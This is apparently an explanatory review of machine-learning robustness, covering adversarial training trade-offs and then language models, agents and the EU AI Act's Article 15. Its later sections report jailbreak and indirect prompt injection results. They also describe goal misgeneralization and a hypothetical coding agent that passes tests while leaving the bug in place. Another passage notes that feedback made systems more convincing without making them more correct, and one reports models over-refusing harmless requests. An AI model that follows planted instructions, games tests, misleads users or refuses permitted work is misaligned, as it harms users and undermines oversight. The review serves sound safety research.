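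Later work found that the strength of the attacks used in training matters too. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ attacks of different sizes, then measured their accuracy under 15 common corruptions. The network trained without attacks was 74.6 percent accurate on the corrupted images. Training against changes of one grey level raised this to 82.7 percent, but training against the usual eight levels lowered it to 73.8 percent.

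Their explanation is that stronger adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images, and accuracy on corrupted images eventually falls with it. Earlier studies mostly used publicly available networks trained at the usual strength, so they found no benefit or some harm. Laugros and colleagues trained on attacks of random strength, between about 1 and 13 grey levels, so most of their training was much stronger than the setting that worked best here.

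The benefit was much smaller on larger photographs. On 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy on corrupted images rose from 47.5 percent to 47.7 percent with ℓ∞ adversarial training and to 48.4 percent with ℓ2, even though Kireev and colleagues had searched for the best attack strength. On CIFAR-10, adding Gaussian noise to half of the training images gave 85.0 percent accuracy on corrupted images, compared with 83.4 percent for the best adversarial training. However, Gaussian noise is one of the 15 test corruptions, which gives that method an advantage.

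The best strength for the training attacks also depends on whether the goal is accuracy or calibration. Kireev and colleagues measured calibration, which is how well a network's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Calibration on corrupted images tended to keep improving as the training attacks got stronger, even at strengths where accuracy was falling. A hospital that acts on the classifier's confidence might therefore choose a different strength from a hospital that uses only its answers.

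Studies have fairly consistently found that adversarial training makes networks less robust to low contrast. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that ordinary ℓ∞ adversarial training can greatly reduce robustness to common corruptions, especially fog and low contrast. Kireev and colleagues found losses on the same two corruptions with every method they compared. One likely reason is that fog and low contrast shrink the differences between pixels, while adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to small differences. This could matter for X-rays, where contrast varies with the scanner and its settings.

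### Two attackers that no classifier can withstand

Protection against one kind of attack can rule out protection against another. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved this in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* for a simple task in which the input contains two kinds of evidence.

Suppose pneumonia leaves two signs in an image, a spot and a haze. The spot is a single pixel that is +1 in 95 percent of patients with pneumonia and −1 in 95 percent of healthy patients. The haze covers 10,000 other pixels, each averaging +0.03 with pneumonia and −0.03 without it, with a standard deviation of 1. One haze pixel is nearly useless for diagnosis, but the total of all 10,000 averages +300 with pneumonia and −300 without it, with a standard deviation of only 100. A classifier that uses this total is right 99.9 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for one that uses the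 spot.

1. One attacker can change every pixel by up to 0.06. To hide pneumonia, this attacker lowers every haze pixel by 0.06, which moves the average total from +300 to −300. The haze classifier is now almost always wrong. The spot falls at most from 1 to 0.94, so the spot classifier is unaffected.
2. Another attacker can change as many pixels as they like, but the changes may add up to no more than 2 (an ℓ1 limit). This attacker moves the spot from +1 to −1, which defeats the spot classifier. Spending the whole 2 on the haze would barely affect a total of 300, so the haze classifier is safe.
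3. A classifier that combines both signs can't escape the problem. If the haze attacker alters a pneumonia X-ray, the result usually has a positive spot and negative haze. If the spot attacker alters a healthy X-ray, the result also usually has a positive spot and negative haze. The two sets of images have exactly the same distribution, so whatever share of one set the classifier gets right, it gets the same share of the other wrong.

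Averaged over the two attackers, every classifier is therefore wrong at least half the time, which is no better than labeling all X-rays normal. More training data or a larger network wouldn't help.

The example is extreme because each attacker has just enough power to reverse one of the signs. Tramèr and Boneh found a milder conflict on CIFAR-10. A network trained against ℓ∞ attacks was 71.0 percent accurate under them, but only 16.4 percent accurate when the attacker could choose between ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes for each image. Much of the protection carried over in the other direction. A network trained against ℓ1 attacks was 66.2 percent accurate under them and 53.4 percent accurate under ℓ∞ attacks, which reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to zero. A network trained against both attacks was 61.1 percent accurate when the attacker could choose, about five points below the 66.2 percent that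 would have been possible without any conflict.

The results were worse on MNIST. A network trained against ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks was only 52 percent accurate once the testers included attacks that don't use gradients. Its apparent resistance to ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks came partly from gradient masking.

A network that withstands two types of attack separately may not withstand a mixture of them. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network on CIFAR-10 to resist ℓ∞ changes as well as small rotations and shifts. Its accuracy was 65.7 percent when the attacker had to pick one type for each image, but 56.0 percent when the attacker could combine a weaker version of each.

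### Rotations and pixel changes

Random rotations cause a similar conflict. In *Can we have it all?* (2021), Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues trained VGG16, an older image network, on CIFAR-10 in several ways. The table gives its accuracy on clean images, under ℓ∞ attacks of eight grey levels, and on images rotated by a random angle of up to 180 degrees in either direction.

| Training | Clean | Attacked | Rotated |
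|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9 | 0.1 | 34.0 |
| Rotations | 85.0 | 0.0 | 83.8 |
| Attacks | 80.1 | 44.9 | 33.1 |
| Attacks, then rotations | 85.5 | 0.0 | 84.0 |
| Rotations, then attacks | 81.0 | 45.8 | 33.2 |
| Both at once | 54.6 | 32.8 | 53.7 |
| Rotations, then both with rising difficulty | 66.6 | 37.2 | 63.0 |

When Kamath and colleagues trained networks in two stages, the second stage erased the protection gained in the first. A developer who makes a network resistant to attacks and then retrains it on rotated images could lose all of that resistance, even as accuracy on both clean and rotated images improves.

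Training on both at once avoids this but greatly reduces accuracy. Kamath and colleagues propose gradually increasing the range of rotations and the strength of the attacks, as shown in the last row. This beats simultaneous training on all three measures, so some of the apparent conflict comes from the training method. Rotations of up to 180 degrees are also a harder test than most chest X-rays would require. But *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) found that the best joint training fell short of specialised training in all but one of the settings it examined.

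Some networks have a symmetry built in, so they need less training on altered images. Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, show how built-in symmetry can help attackers. If a linear classifier must give the same score to every shifted version of an image, with pixels that leave one edge returning at the opposite one, it has to weight all the pixels equally and so can use only the average brightness.

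Suppose every image has 10,000 pixels, all zero except one, which is +1 in one class and −1 in the other. If that pixel is always in the same place, a classifier that reads only that pixel withstands any ℓ2 change smaller than 1. The shift-invariant classifier has to use the sum of all the pixels, which an attacker can bring to zero by changing each pixel by 0.0001, an ℓ2 change of only 0.01.

*Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (2025), however, presents one built-in symmetry, equivariance, as an effective way to reduce vulnerability to attacks. In an equivariant network, the internal representation changes in step with a rotation or other transformation of the image. The effect of a built-in symmetry probably depends on how much useful information the classifier loses by treating the transformed images alike.

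### Misleading clues

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) found in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that training a network against adversarial attacks often makes it rely more on misleading clues, the features that go with the right answer in the training data but have no real connection to it. Many researchers have blamed adversarial examples on these clues, but if that were the whole explanation, such training should make a network rely on them less.

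Suppose a linear model can use two features that nearly always agree in training, a real sign of disease and a clue to which hospital the case came from. It could give the real sign a weight of 1 and ignore the clue, or give each a weight of 0.5, and its predictions would be almost the same. An attacker who can change the input by an ℓ2 distance of up to ε can move the first version's output by up to ε. The second version's weights have a length of √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71, so the same attacker can move its output by only 0.71ε. Adversarial training therefore favors using the clue. At a new hospital, where the clue no longer agrees with the disease, the model loses half of its useful signal.

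Under an ℓ∞ limit, robustness depends on the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 for both versions, so the clue offers no advantage. The clue does help when it varies over a larger scale. If its values are three times as large, for example, a weight of 0.17 gives it the same influence as before, and the weights add up to only 0.67. Moayeri and colleagues' calculations follow the same pattern. Training with ℓ1 and ℓ2 limits increased reliance on misleading features, while ℓ∞ training did so only when those features had a larger scale than the real ones.

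They then tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, half trained against ℓ2 attacks and half against ℓ∞ attacks. One test places objects on backgrounds taken either from other images of the same class or from random images, and measures how much lower accuracy is with the random ones. Accuracy fell more than it did for ordinary networks in nine of the ten ℓ2 networks and five of the ten ℓ∞ networks. One ℓ2 network lost 18.9 percent of its original accuracy, compared with 9.7 percent for the ordinary version. On pictures of water birds and land birds with swapped backgrounds, all ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks had a larger accuracy gap than their ordinary counterparts.

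How much adversarial training hurt accuracy depended on the kind of shift. Under ImageNet-C's corruptions, which leave the link between object and background intact, the adversarially trained networks lost about as much accuracy as expected from their lower scores on ordinary images. On ObjectNet, they lost more than expected. Moayeri and colleagues attribute this to backgrounds, but ObjectNet also shows objects from unusual angles. Kamath and colleagues found that stronger adversarial training makes predictions less stable under rotation, which could account for some of the loss. The tests with swapped backgrounds are better evidence for the role of backgrounds because they change nothing else.

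A misleading clue can make a network look safer. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images slightly red or green so that the color partly predicted the class. The more reliable the tint was, the more accurate the trained network was under attack, as long as tint and class were linked in the same way in the test images. A pneumonia classifier that relied on clues that identified the hospital could likewise do well in an attack test at the original hospitals but fail at a new one.

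Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found conditions under which the effect reverses. They trained a linear classifier on artificial data with a real feature and a misleading one, used it to create adversarial examples, and trained a second classifier on those. They then tested the second classifier on balanced data, where the misleading feature was no help. When the perturbations were limited in ℓ∞ norm, training on the adversarial examples improved accuracy after this shift if the misleading feature was only moderately reliable in training. It could also improve accuracy when that feature was highly reliable, provided the real one separated the classes more clearly.

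To see how the improvement can happen, suppose the real feature has an average value of 2 and the misleading one has an average value of 1. An ℓ∞ attack that lowers both by 0.5 leaves 1.5 and 0.5. The real feature goes from twice as strong as the misleading one to three times as strong, so the new classifier relies on it more. If the misleading feature is stronger at the start, the same attack makes the classifier rely more on that feature instead. With ℓ2 attacks, Wang and colleagues found no consistent improvement.

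Experiments with standard adversarial training gave similar results, but again only for linear classifiers on artificial data. In real images, it is hard to measure how clearly each feature separates the classes, so a hospital can't easily tell in advance whether adversarial training would make its classifier rely more on the disease or on the scanner.

### Wrong labels and nearby attacks

Label noise also affects robustness to attacks. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) study networks that memorise wrong labels and still do well on ordinary test data. They prove that under some conditions, any classifier that fits all the wrong labels must have adversarial examples close to most inputs.

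Suppose X-rays fall into 100 equally common clusters, each containing only one class, and no image is farther than ρ from the center of its cluster. Someone flips 2 percent of the training labels at random. With about 46,000 training images, the chance that every cluster contains a mislabeled image is at least 99 percent. A classifier that has memorized all the labels gets each of those images wrong. Every other image in a cluster is within 2ρ of a mislabeled one, so an attacker who can move an image that far can always turn it into one the classifier gets wrong.

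Ordinary accuracy may not reveal this problem, because the classifier could be wrong only on the mislabeled training images, which a new patient's X-ray would almost never match exactly. As with domain shift, more data would make the problem worse at a fixed rate of label errors. With 16 percent of the labels flipped, about 5,800 images would be enough.

How much this matters in practice depends on the size of the clusters. If 2ρ is a change that any radiologist would notice, the theorem has little bearing on subtle attacks. In 10,000 dimensions, two images whose values vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 are typically about 141 apart, so the nearest mislabelled image may be much too far away for an attacker to exploit. In experiments, Sanyal and colleagues found that vulnerability increased with label noise in networks that had memorised their training data. But they found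 that real networks are much more vulnerable than memorised labels alone would explain, and that removing the wrong labels doesn't make a network robust.

Memorising can help an attacker in other ways too. In the earlier scanner example, with a weight of 0.1 on each of 100 irrelevant features, an attacker could bring the X-ray's total from 2 to zero by changing each feature by only 0.2. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) proves that fitting noise can enormously increase errors under attack, even when the true relationship between inputs and answers is robust.

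Memorising noisy labels isn't always harmful, however. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (Chen, Cao and Gu, 2021) proves that a linear classifier trained against moderate attacks can fit noisy labels and still be close to the best possible accuracy, both with and without an attack. The harm therefore depends on the training method and the strength of the attack as well as the number of wrong labels.

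Adversarial training also seems to limit memorising. Sanyal and colleagues found mislabelled images in both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and adversarially trained networks failed to fit some of them. The networks also failed to fit some unusual images with correct labels, such as one of a rare-looking dog. This may explain part of the drop in accuracy that adversarial training causes. A hospital model trained this way could learn fewer errors from bad labels but miss more diagnoses in patients whose disease looks unusual.

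### What happens during fine-tuning

Developers now often take a network trained on a large general collection and adapt it to their task, which is called fine-tuning. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) tracked how robustness changed during fine-tuning in 231 models. They started from a vision transformer trained on 14 million images and used seven fine-tuning methods, some of which update the whole network and others only small parts of it. On five data sets, they measured accuracy under attacks that changed pixels by up to one grey level. On a sixth, which includes photographs, sketches and clip art, they measured accuracy after a domain shift.

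On Caltech256, a collection of everyday objects, several of the methods reached about 90 percent ordinary accuracy within 1,000 training steps. Accuracy under attack rose to about 25 percent near step 400, then fell to about 10 percent by the end. Li and colleagues saw the same rise and fall across methods and data sets, though it was gentler on simple tasks such as CIFAR-10. They suggest that the network first adapts the general features it already has, then gains its last few points of accuracy from features an attacker can easily change.

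Accuracy after a domain shift, by contrast, rose with ordinary accuracy and then levelled off, declining only slightly late in training. This supports the sceptic's view for domain shift, but a developer who took the sceptic's advice to monitor accuracy on new data would have missed the growing vulnerability to attacks.

The best method also differed between the two kinds of robustness. Updating the whole network gave the highest average accuracy after a domain shift, 73 percent compared with 61 percent for updating only the final layer. But it gave one of the poorer balances between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack. Li and colleagues didn't train any of these models to withstand attacks, so their results may not apply to models with defences.

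### Help, no effect and harm

The table sorts the main results by their effect on the other kind of robustness.

| Effect | Source of the effect | Robustness affected | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help | Training on one type of noise or blur | Other types of noise or blur | The changes belong to the same family |
| Help | Adversarial training | Noise and blur | Weak training attacks also raise average accuracy under corruption, mainly on small images |
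| Help | Training against ℓ1 attacks | ℓ∞ attacks | Shown on CIFAR-10 at the limits tested |
| Help | ℓ∞ adversarial examples in training | Domain shift | The clue is only moderately reliable, or the real feature is clearer; shown on artificial data |
| No effect | Training on common perturbations | Attacks | The attacker has a full copy of the network |
| No effect | Adversarial training | ImageNet-C corruptions on average | After allowing for lower ordinary accuracy |
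| Harm | Adversarial training | Fog and low contrast | Found in several studies, mostly with strong training attacks |
| Harm | Adversarial training, especially with ℓ2 attacks | New backgrounds | The shift breaks a link that held in training |
| Harm | Retraining on rotations | Attacks | The network had earlier training against attacks |
| Harm | Memorising wrong labels | Attacks | A wrong label is within the attacker's reach, or fitting it adds weight to irrelevant features |
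| Harm | Long fine-tuning | Attacks | No defence during training |

Adversarial training appears under all three effects, which is hard to capture in a single score. With a score that measures only resistance to small pixel changes, as CLEVER does, a higher-scoring model could be more accurate on blurred X-rays and less accurate on low-contrast ones. Averaging several tests wouldn't solve this, because the result would depend on how many tests of each kind the average included, as it did with Laugros and colleagues' ten changes.

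Some evidence suggests that robustness to different attacks has a common factor, though it concerns images more than classifiers. Tramèr and Boneh's jointly trained CIFAR-10 network was 64.1 percent accurate on average under ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks. If its successes against the two attacks had been unrelated, it would have classified about 41 percent of the images correctly under both. It did so for 61.1 percent, so the images it got right under one attack were mostly those it got right under the other. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that some images are easier to classify robustly, whatever the attack. A hospital could use this to pick out X-rays that need a second reading, but it would still have to test each classifier against the changes it expects.

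## What robustness means for language models and agents

Most of the evidence so far comes from networks that sort images into classes. A language model, the type of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model that can also act, for instance by searching the web, editing files or booking a flight. A claim that such a system is robust must still specify a target, a modifier, a domain and a tolerance, but some choices that work for images make little sense for text.

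### What counts as a small change to a text

Making every pixel of an X-ray one grey level brighter doesn't change what the picture shows. Text has no equivalent small change that always preserves meaning. Adding "not" to "the movie was good" reverses its meaning, while "an enjoyable thriller" means much the same as the original phrase but shares no words with it.

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, criticize researchers for applying the image notion of robustness to text. A network converts each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so a text becomes a point in a space with many dimensions. Researchers can then draw a norm ball around that point and require the same answer everywhere inside. But almost no point in the ball corresponds to actual words. Suppose the network goes wrong at a distance of 0.1, at a point that no text can produce, and the nearest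 real word that causes an error is at 0.5. A certificate for the ball would have to stop at 0.1, even though no real word closer than 0.5 causes an error.

Word-substitution robustness fixes this by checking only the points that are words. It measures whether the answer stays the same when someone swaps words for their neighbors in the embedding. The test might cover "the film was nice", but it can't cover a rephrasing such as "an enjoyable thriller". Neighbors can also have opposite meanings, because embeddings tend to place words that occur in similar contexts close together. If "good" and "bad" are neighbors, a classifier has to give opposite reviews the same label to count as robust.

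La Malfa and Kwiatkowska propose semantic robustness instead. The tester picks a linguistic rule, such as negation, and uses it to generate variants of a text, each with a known correct label. If p is the model's performance on the original task and p′ its performance on the variants, the model is robust to the rule when

average of p′ ≥ p − τ

where τ is the tolerance. The target is now accuracy, so when the rule turns a good review into a bad one, the model has to change its answer to pass.

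They tested small networks trained on film reviews, using sentence templates for three constructions: simple negation, mixed sentiment (such as a good actor in a bad film) and sarcasm. They also tested BERT, a 2018 language model trained on a large amount of ordinary text and then on the reviews. The table gives accuracy in percent. Guessing would score about 50.

| Network | Ordinary reviews | Negation | Mixed sentiment | Sarcasm |
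|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 90 | 40 | 47 | 51 |
| Convolutional | 91 | 40 | 50 | 47 |
| LSTM | 91 | 48 | 51 | 56 |
| Self-attention | 90 | 48 | 55 | 52 |
| BERT | 90 | 79 | 70 | 85 |

All five models do about equally well on ordinary reviews, so their accuracy there doesn't show that only BERT handles negation well. Adding examples of negation to the training data raised the LSTM's score to 64 percent and the self-attention network's to 60 percent, but helped the other two only slightly.

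La Malfa and Kwiatkowska also used interval bound propagation to train networks that resist small changes in the embedding. This training did not reliably improve accuracy on the three constructions. On the mixed-sentiment templates, the fully connected network's accuracy fell from 47 to 29 percent. That is weak evidence of harm, because its accuracy rose from 70 to 72 percent on sentences with the same construction from an existing collection.

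Semantic robustness is largely just accuracy on new data, in this case reviews that contain negation. The definition adds a reason to choose those data: negation matters to readers, whereas distance in the embedding doesn't.

Hornischer suggests that for language models, "relevantly similar" inputs could be synonymous ones. If they must be exactly synonymous, his chain argument no longer works, because every text in the chain has the same meaning as the first. But the problem returns with near-synonyms. A chain can run from "excellent" to "terrible" through "good", "decent", "mediocre" and "poor", and a classifier has to change its answer somewhere along it.

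### Four demands on a current model

People who call a language model robust usually have one of four things in mind.

| Demand | Target | Modifier |
|---|---|---|
| The same answer to a reworded question | The answer | The wording, with the meaning unchanged |
| Correct answers in unfamiliar subjects | Accuracy | The subject |
| Refusal of harmful requests under pressure | The refusal | How the user phrases and repeats the request |
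| Loyalty to the user | The user's task | Instructions that an outsider has planted in a document |

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, gave 13 models several paraphrases of questions about facts and mathematics, with random sampling turned off. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than about 5 percentage points, but individual answers were much less stable. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, GPT-3.5 was right 52.3 percent of the time with the original wording and 52.7 percent when its majority answer across the different wordings was counted. Yet 16.5 percent of its answers switched between right and wrong, with gains and losses mostly cancelling out. The highest such rate for any model and question set was about 23 percent.

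Faghih and colleagues also report that up to 47 percent of the question sets contained conflicting answers. This figure is less reliable, since one faulty paraphrase can cause a conflict. Human checkers agreed that 92 to 98 percent of the paraphrases kept the original question's meaning. If each question had ten paraphrases and 4 percent of all paraphrases were faulty, about a third of the sets would contain at least one faulty one. However, a stricter check didn't change the conclusions.

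Scoring can also exaggerate how sensitive models are to prompt wording. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and traced much of the apparent sensitivity to rigid scoring, which marks a correct answer wrong if the model uses a synonym.

The newest OpenAI model in Faghih and colleagues' study was GPT-4.1, from 2025. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as agents, some as recent as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on instructions rewritten with the typos and abbreviations of hurried users. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on customer-service tasks, but several lost a lot on GAIA, a set of open-ended research tasks. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a customer-service agent has few actions to choose from, so a slight misreading does little damage, while a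 research agent may run a completely different search. Their score divides accuracy after rewording by accuracy before it, so it would not detect newly failed tasks that are offset by newly solved ones.

*Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) found that both models answered 15 questions about bird flu consistently, whether the prompt was repeated or reworded. For 13 of the questions, GPT-5 scored higher for consistency across reworded prompts than across repeats of the same prompt, so rewording added no visible instability. The scores measure whether answers agree in meaning, not whether they are correct.

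In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran 46 tests on 121 models, including one for "out-of-distribution robustness". The 20 models with the best overall results scored between 82.4 and 91.6 on that test. In it, models classify the sentiment of short texts as positive or negative after the texts have been rewritten in the style of Shakespeare, the Bible or a tweet. Because the rewriting changes the style but not the subject, a model could pass the test and still be very bad at an unfamiliar subject such as veterinary law.

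Faghih and colleagues' results show that accuracy can vary greatly by subject. GPT-4.1 answered 94.0 percent of school mathematics problems correctly but only 38.3 percent of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Rewording the SimpleQA questions lowered its accuracy only to 37.4 percent, so its average accuracy there was stable but low. Neither score shows whether the subject was unfamiliar to the model. As with CLIP, that depends on the training data, which outsiders usually can't inspect.

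**Refusals under attack.** *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) covers three Anthropic models and 7,826 harmful requests. Two families of automated attack run against all three models succeeded 2.72 percent of the time against Fable 5, 5.76 percent against Opus 4.8 and 8.19 percent against Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 was the newest of the three, so a buyer can't assume an update improves refusals.

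Robustness also depends on the type of attack. Fixed disguises for a request almost never worked, and most of the successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's replies. Averaging the two would overstate the models' robustness, because a real attacker can choose the kind that works. Robustness varies with language too. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) compared American English with Mexican Spanish and warns against treating the English results as representative. The particular request explained more of the variation in outcomes than the choice of model did.

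A model that refused everything would meet this demand perfectly, just as a classifier that labels every X-ray normal gets a perfect CLEVER score. So Deniz and colleagues also measured how often models answer harmless requests that sound dangerous. Claude 3.5 scored 99.3 on their general safety tests but refused about a third of these requests. Across all the models, resistance to attacks and willingness to answer harmless requests were negatively correlated (−0.39).

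An agent that reads a user's email may come across a message with instructions planted to take control of it, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. To be robust to this attack, the agent has to use the information in the message without following the planted instructions. Its output shouldn't be required to stay the same when the email changes, because a summary should reflect what the email says.

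*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people attempted about 272,000 attacks on 13 models. An attack generally counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for, so real attackers would usually have a harder time.

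Even with a 0.5 percent success rate per attempt, an attacker would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts, if the attempts were independent. In the competition, successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to attempts, and Claude Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. More capable models weren't reliably safer. Across 13 models, the correlation between attack success rates and scores on a difficult science test was −0.31, which is not statistically significant.

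### Whether the rankings agree

If these demands all depended on one underlying quality, a model that did well on one should do well on the others. Deniz and colleagues tested the same models on several of them. The table shows one leading model from each of five developers. The first column of scores is for sentences altered to cause mistakes, and higher is better in every column.

| Model | Altered sentences | Unusual style | Refusal under attack | Harmless requests answered |
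|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 77.2 | 91.6 | 70.3 | 94.4 |
| Grok 4 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 73.2 | 88.3 |
| GPT-5 | 71.6 | 89.5 | 90.2 | 87.9 |
| Claude 4.5 | 61.6 | 88.1 | 98.5 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 69.8 | 86.5 | 99.5 | 79.6 |

For these five models, the ranking on refusals is the exact reverse of the ranking on style, but with only five models this could happen by chance. Among the 20 models with the best overall scores, the correlation between the two columns is about −0.45. That figure is biased, because a model with weak refusals gets into the top 20 only if it is strong elsewhere, which creates an apparent trade-off. It is safer to conclude that a good style score is no evidence of good refusals.

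Some kinds of robustness are correlated. Across the full set of models, scores on altered sentences and scores on unusual style had a correlation of 0.75. Both tests mostly involve classifying short texts, so this resembles how protection against one type of image noise carries over to another.

Deniz and colleagues also reranked the top 15 models under six sets of priorities, such as those of a hospital or a programming assistant. GPT-4o moved by as many as 13 places, and 27 percent of the pairwise comparisons between models reversed. The priorities covered privacy and other qualities as well as robustness, but the result fits Tamponi and colleagues' view that a model's intended use should determine how it is tested.

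Rabanser and colleagues compared rewording with technical faults and new data formats. Nearly all the models scored close to the maximum on faults and formats, but their scores on rewording varied widely. The fault test may have been too easy. It triggered a fault in 20 percent of calls to outside tools, but the published procedure retries each failed call up to three times, with successive recovery chances of 30, 50 and 70 percent, so the agent would have to deal with a fault in only about 2 percent of calls.

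*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports results from 22 models on the two demands that involve attackers. Direct attacks by the user succeeded 5.7 percent of the time, while planted instructions succeeded 27.1 percent of the time. For actions that the agent's rules prohibited, the gap was wider, at 4.2 and 36.8 percent. These averages don't show whether the same models did best on both, but a low failure rate on direct attacks is a poor guide to the rate on planted instructions.

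Models can be roughly ranked on resistance to planted instructions alone. Dziemian and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded against one model and tried them on others. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time on other models, while none of those collected against Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A single score may therefore summarize this kind of robustness fairly, at least for the attacks tried so far.

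### When abilities survive and the goal doesn't

A system can also keep all its abilities after a shift but use them for the wrong purpose. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent, a small network, learned by trial and error and was rewarded for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles and monsters, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

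The same modifier, the position of the coin, affected two targets differently. The agent's ability to get through a level was robust to it, but its tendency to collect the coin was not. Langosco and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralization, and distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. They define the agent's goal in terms of its behavior. To count as goal misgeneralization, the agent must earn a low reward while its path fits the hypothesis that it is pursuing *some* reward better than the hypothesis that it is following fixed rules with no aim. They consider this failure potentially more dangerous than a capability failure, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than one that is stuck.

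Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Varying the position worked less well in a maze where the agent had to reach a piece of cheese. The agent kept heading for the usual corner unless the cheese had appeared over quite a large area in training.

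This remedy also requires developers to know which clue is misleading. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explores a method that doesn't require this knowledge. The method favors training levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result, which are likely to include the rare levels where following the clue doesn't achieve the real goal.

Suppose a language model agent learns to fix software in projects with thorough tests, where the tests pass exactly when the bug is fixed. In a project with poor tests, it might skilfully get the tests to pass but leave the bug in place, and measures of programming ability would not reveal the problem.

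There is less evidence for language models than for games, partly because several failures look alike. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. It classes this as goal misspecification, because the feedback rewarded the wrong thing. In CoinRun, by contrast, the reward was correct but the agent learned the wrong goal from it.

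*Technical Report* (2025) studies goal drift, a related problem in which an agent starts with the right goal but loses it during a task. The agents first worked toward a different goal, and the longer they did so, the further the goals they stated at the end departed from the original one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never stated a changed goal in 240 runs, so the weakness varied between models.

Checking each step of an agent's work can fail to reveal that the agent is pursuing the wrong goal. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the evidence for such checks comes mainly from mathematics, where a step is right or wrong on its own. Every step the CoinRun agent took toward the end of the level was competent, so a checker that looked only for mistakes in running and jumping would have approved them all.

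## Whether law and technical standards can require robustness in general

A hospital can choose tests that suit its own wards, but lawmakers have to write rules for products they have never seen. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires every "high-risk" AI system to be robust. That category includes many uses in education, employment and law enforcement. It also includes AI in products such as medical devices if the product needs an outside assessment, so the X-ray classifier would probably qualify.

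### What Article 15 requires

Article 15(1), as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. The article gives no figures and does not define robustness. It leaves measurement to benchmarks that the Commission is supposed to encourage.

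Paragraph 4, on robustness, requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether inside the system or in its environment. Makers may achieve this with backups or fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning after its sale, they must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs affect later inputs. Paragraph 5 covers attacks, as part of cybersecurity. The table shows where each change that could affect the X-ray classifier fits.

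| Change | Place in Article 15 |
|---|---|
| Blur or a faulty detector | Paragraph 4, as an error or fault |
| A new hospital | Not named; arguably an "inconsistency" in the environment |
| Data altered by the classifier's own use | Paragraph 4 names feedback loops only for systems that go on learning |
| Accidental errors in the training labels | Not named; a separate article covers data quality |
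| Training data corrupted on purpose | Paragraph 5 |
| Adversarial examples | Paragraph 5 |

The article is therefore most specific about attacks and never mentions domain shift, which is the better-documented problem for medical classifiers.

NIST, the American standards agency, similarly separates robustness from security. Its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, treats robustness as part of being "valid and reliable" and lists adversarial examples and data poisoning under "secure and resilient". NIST also publishes a classification of attacks on machine learning. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) discusses robustness at length for aircraft, trains and cars but leaves out cybersecurity.

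The separation makes sense because a backup scanner helps with a broken detector but not with an attacker, and training on common perturbations gives almost no protection against attacks. But separate rules make it easy to overlook conflicts between them. A maker might use adversarial training to comply with paragraph 5 and end up with a classifier that does worse on low-contrast X-rays, which paragraph 4 covers. To catch this, someone has to run both sets of tests on the same final model.

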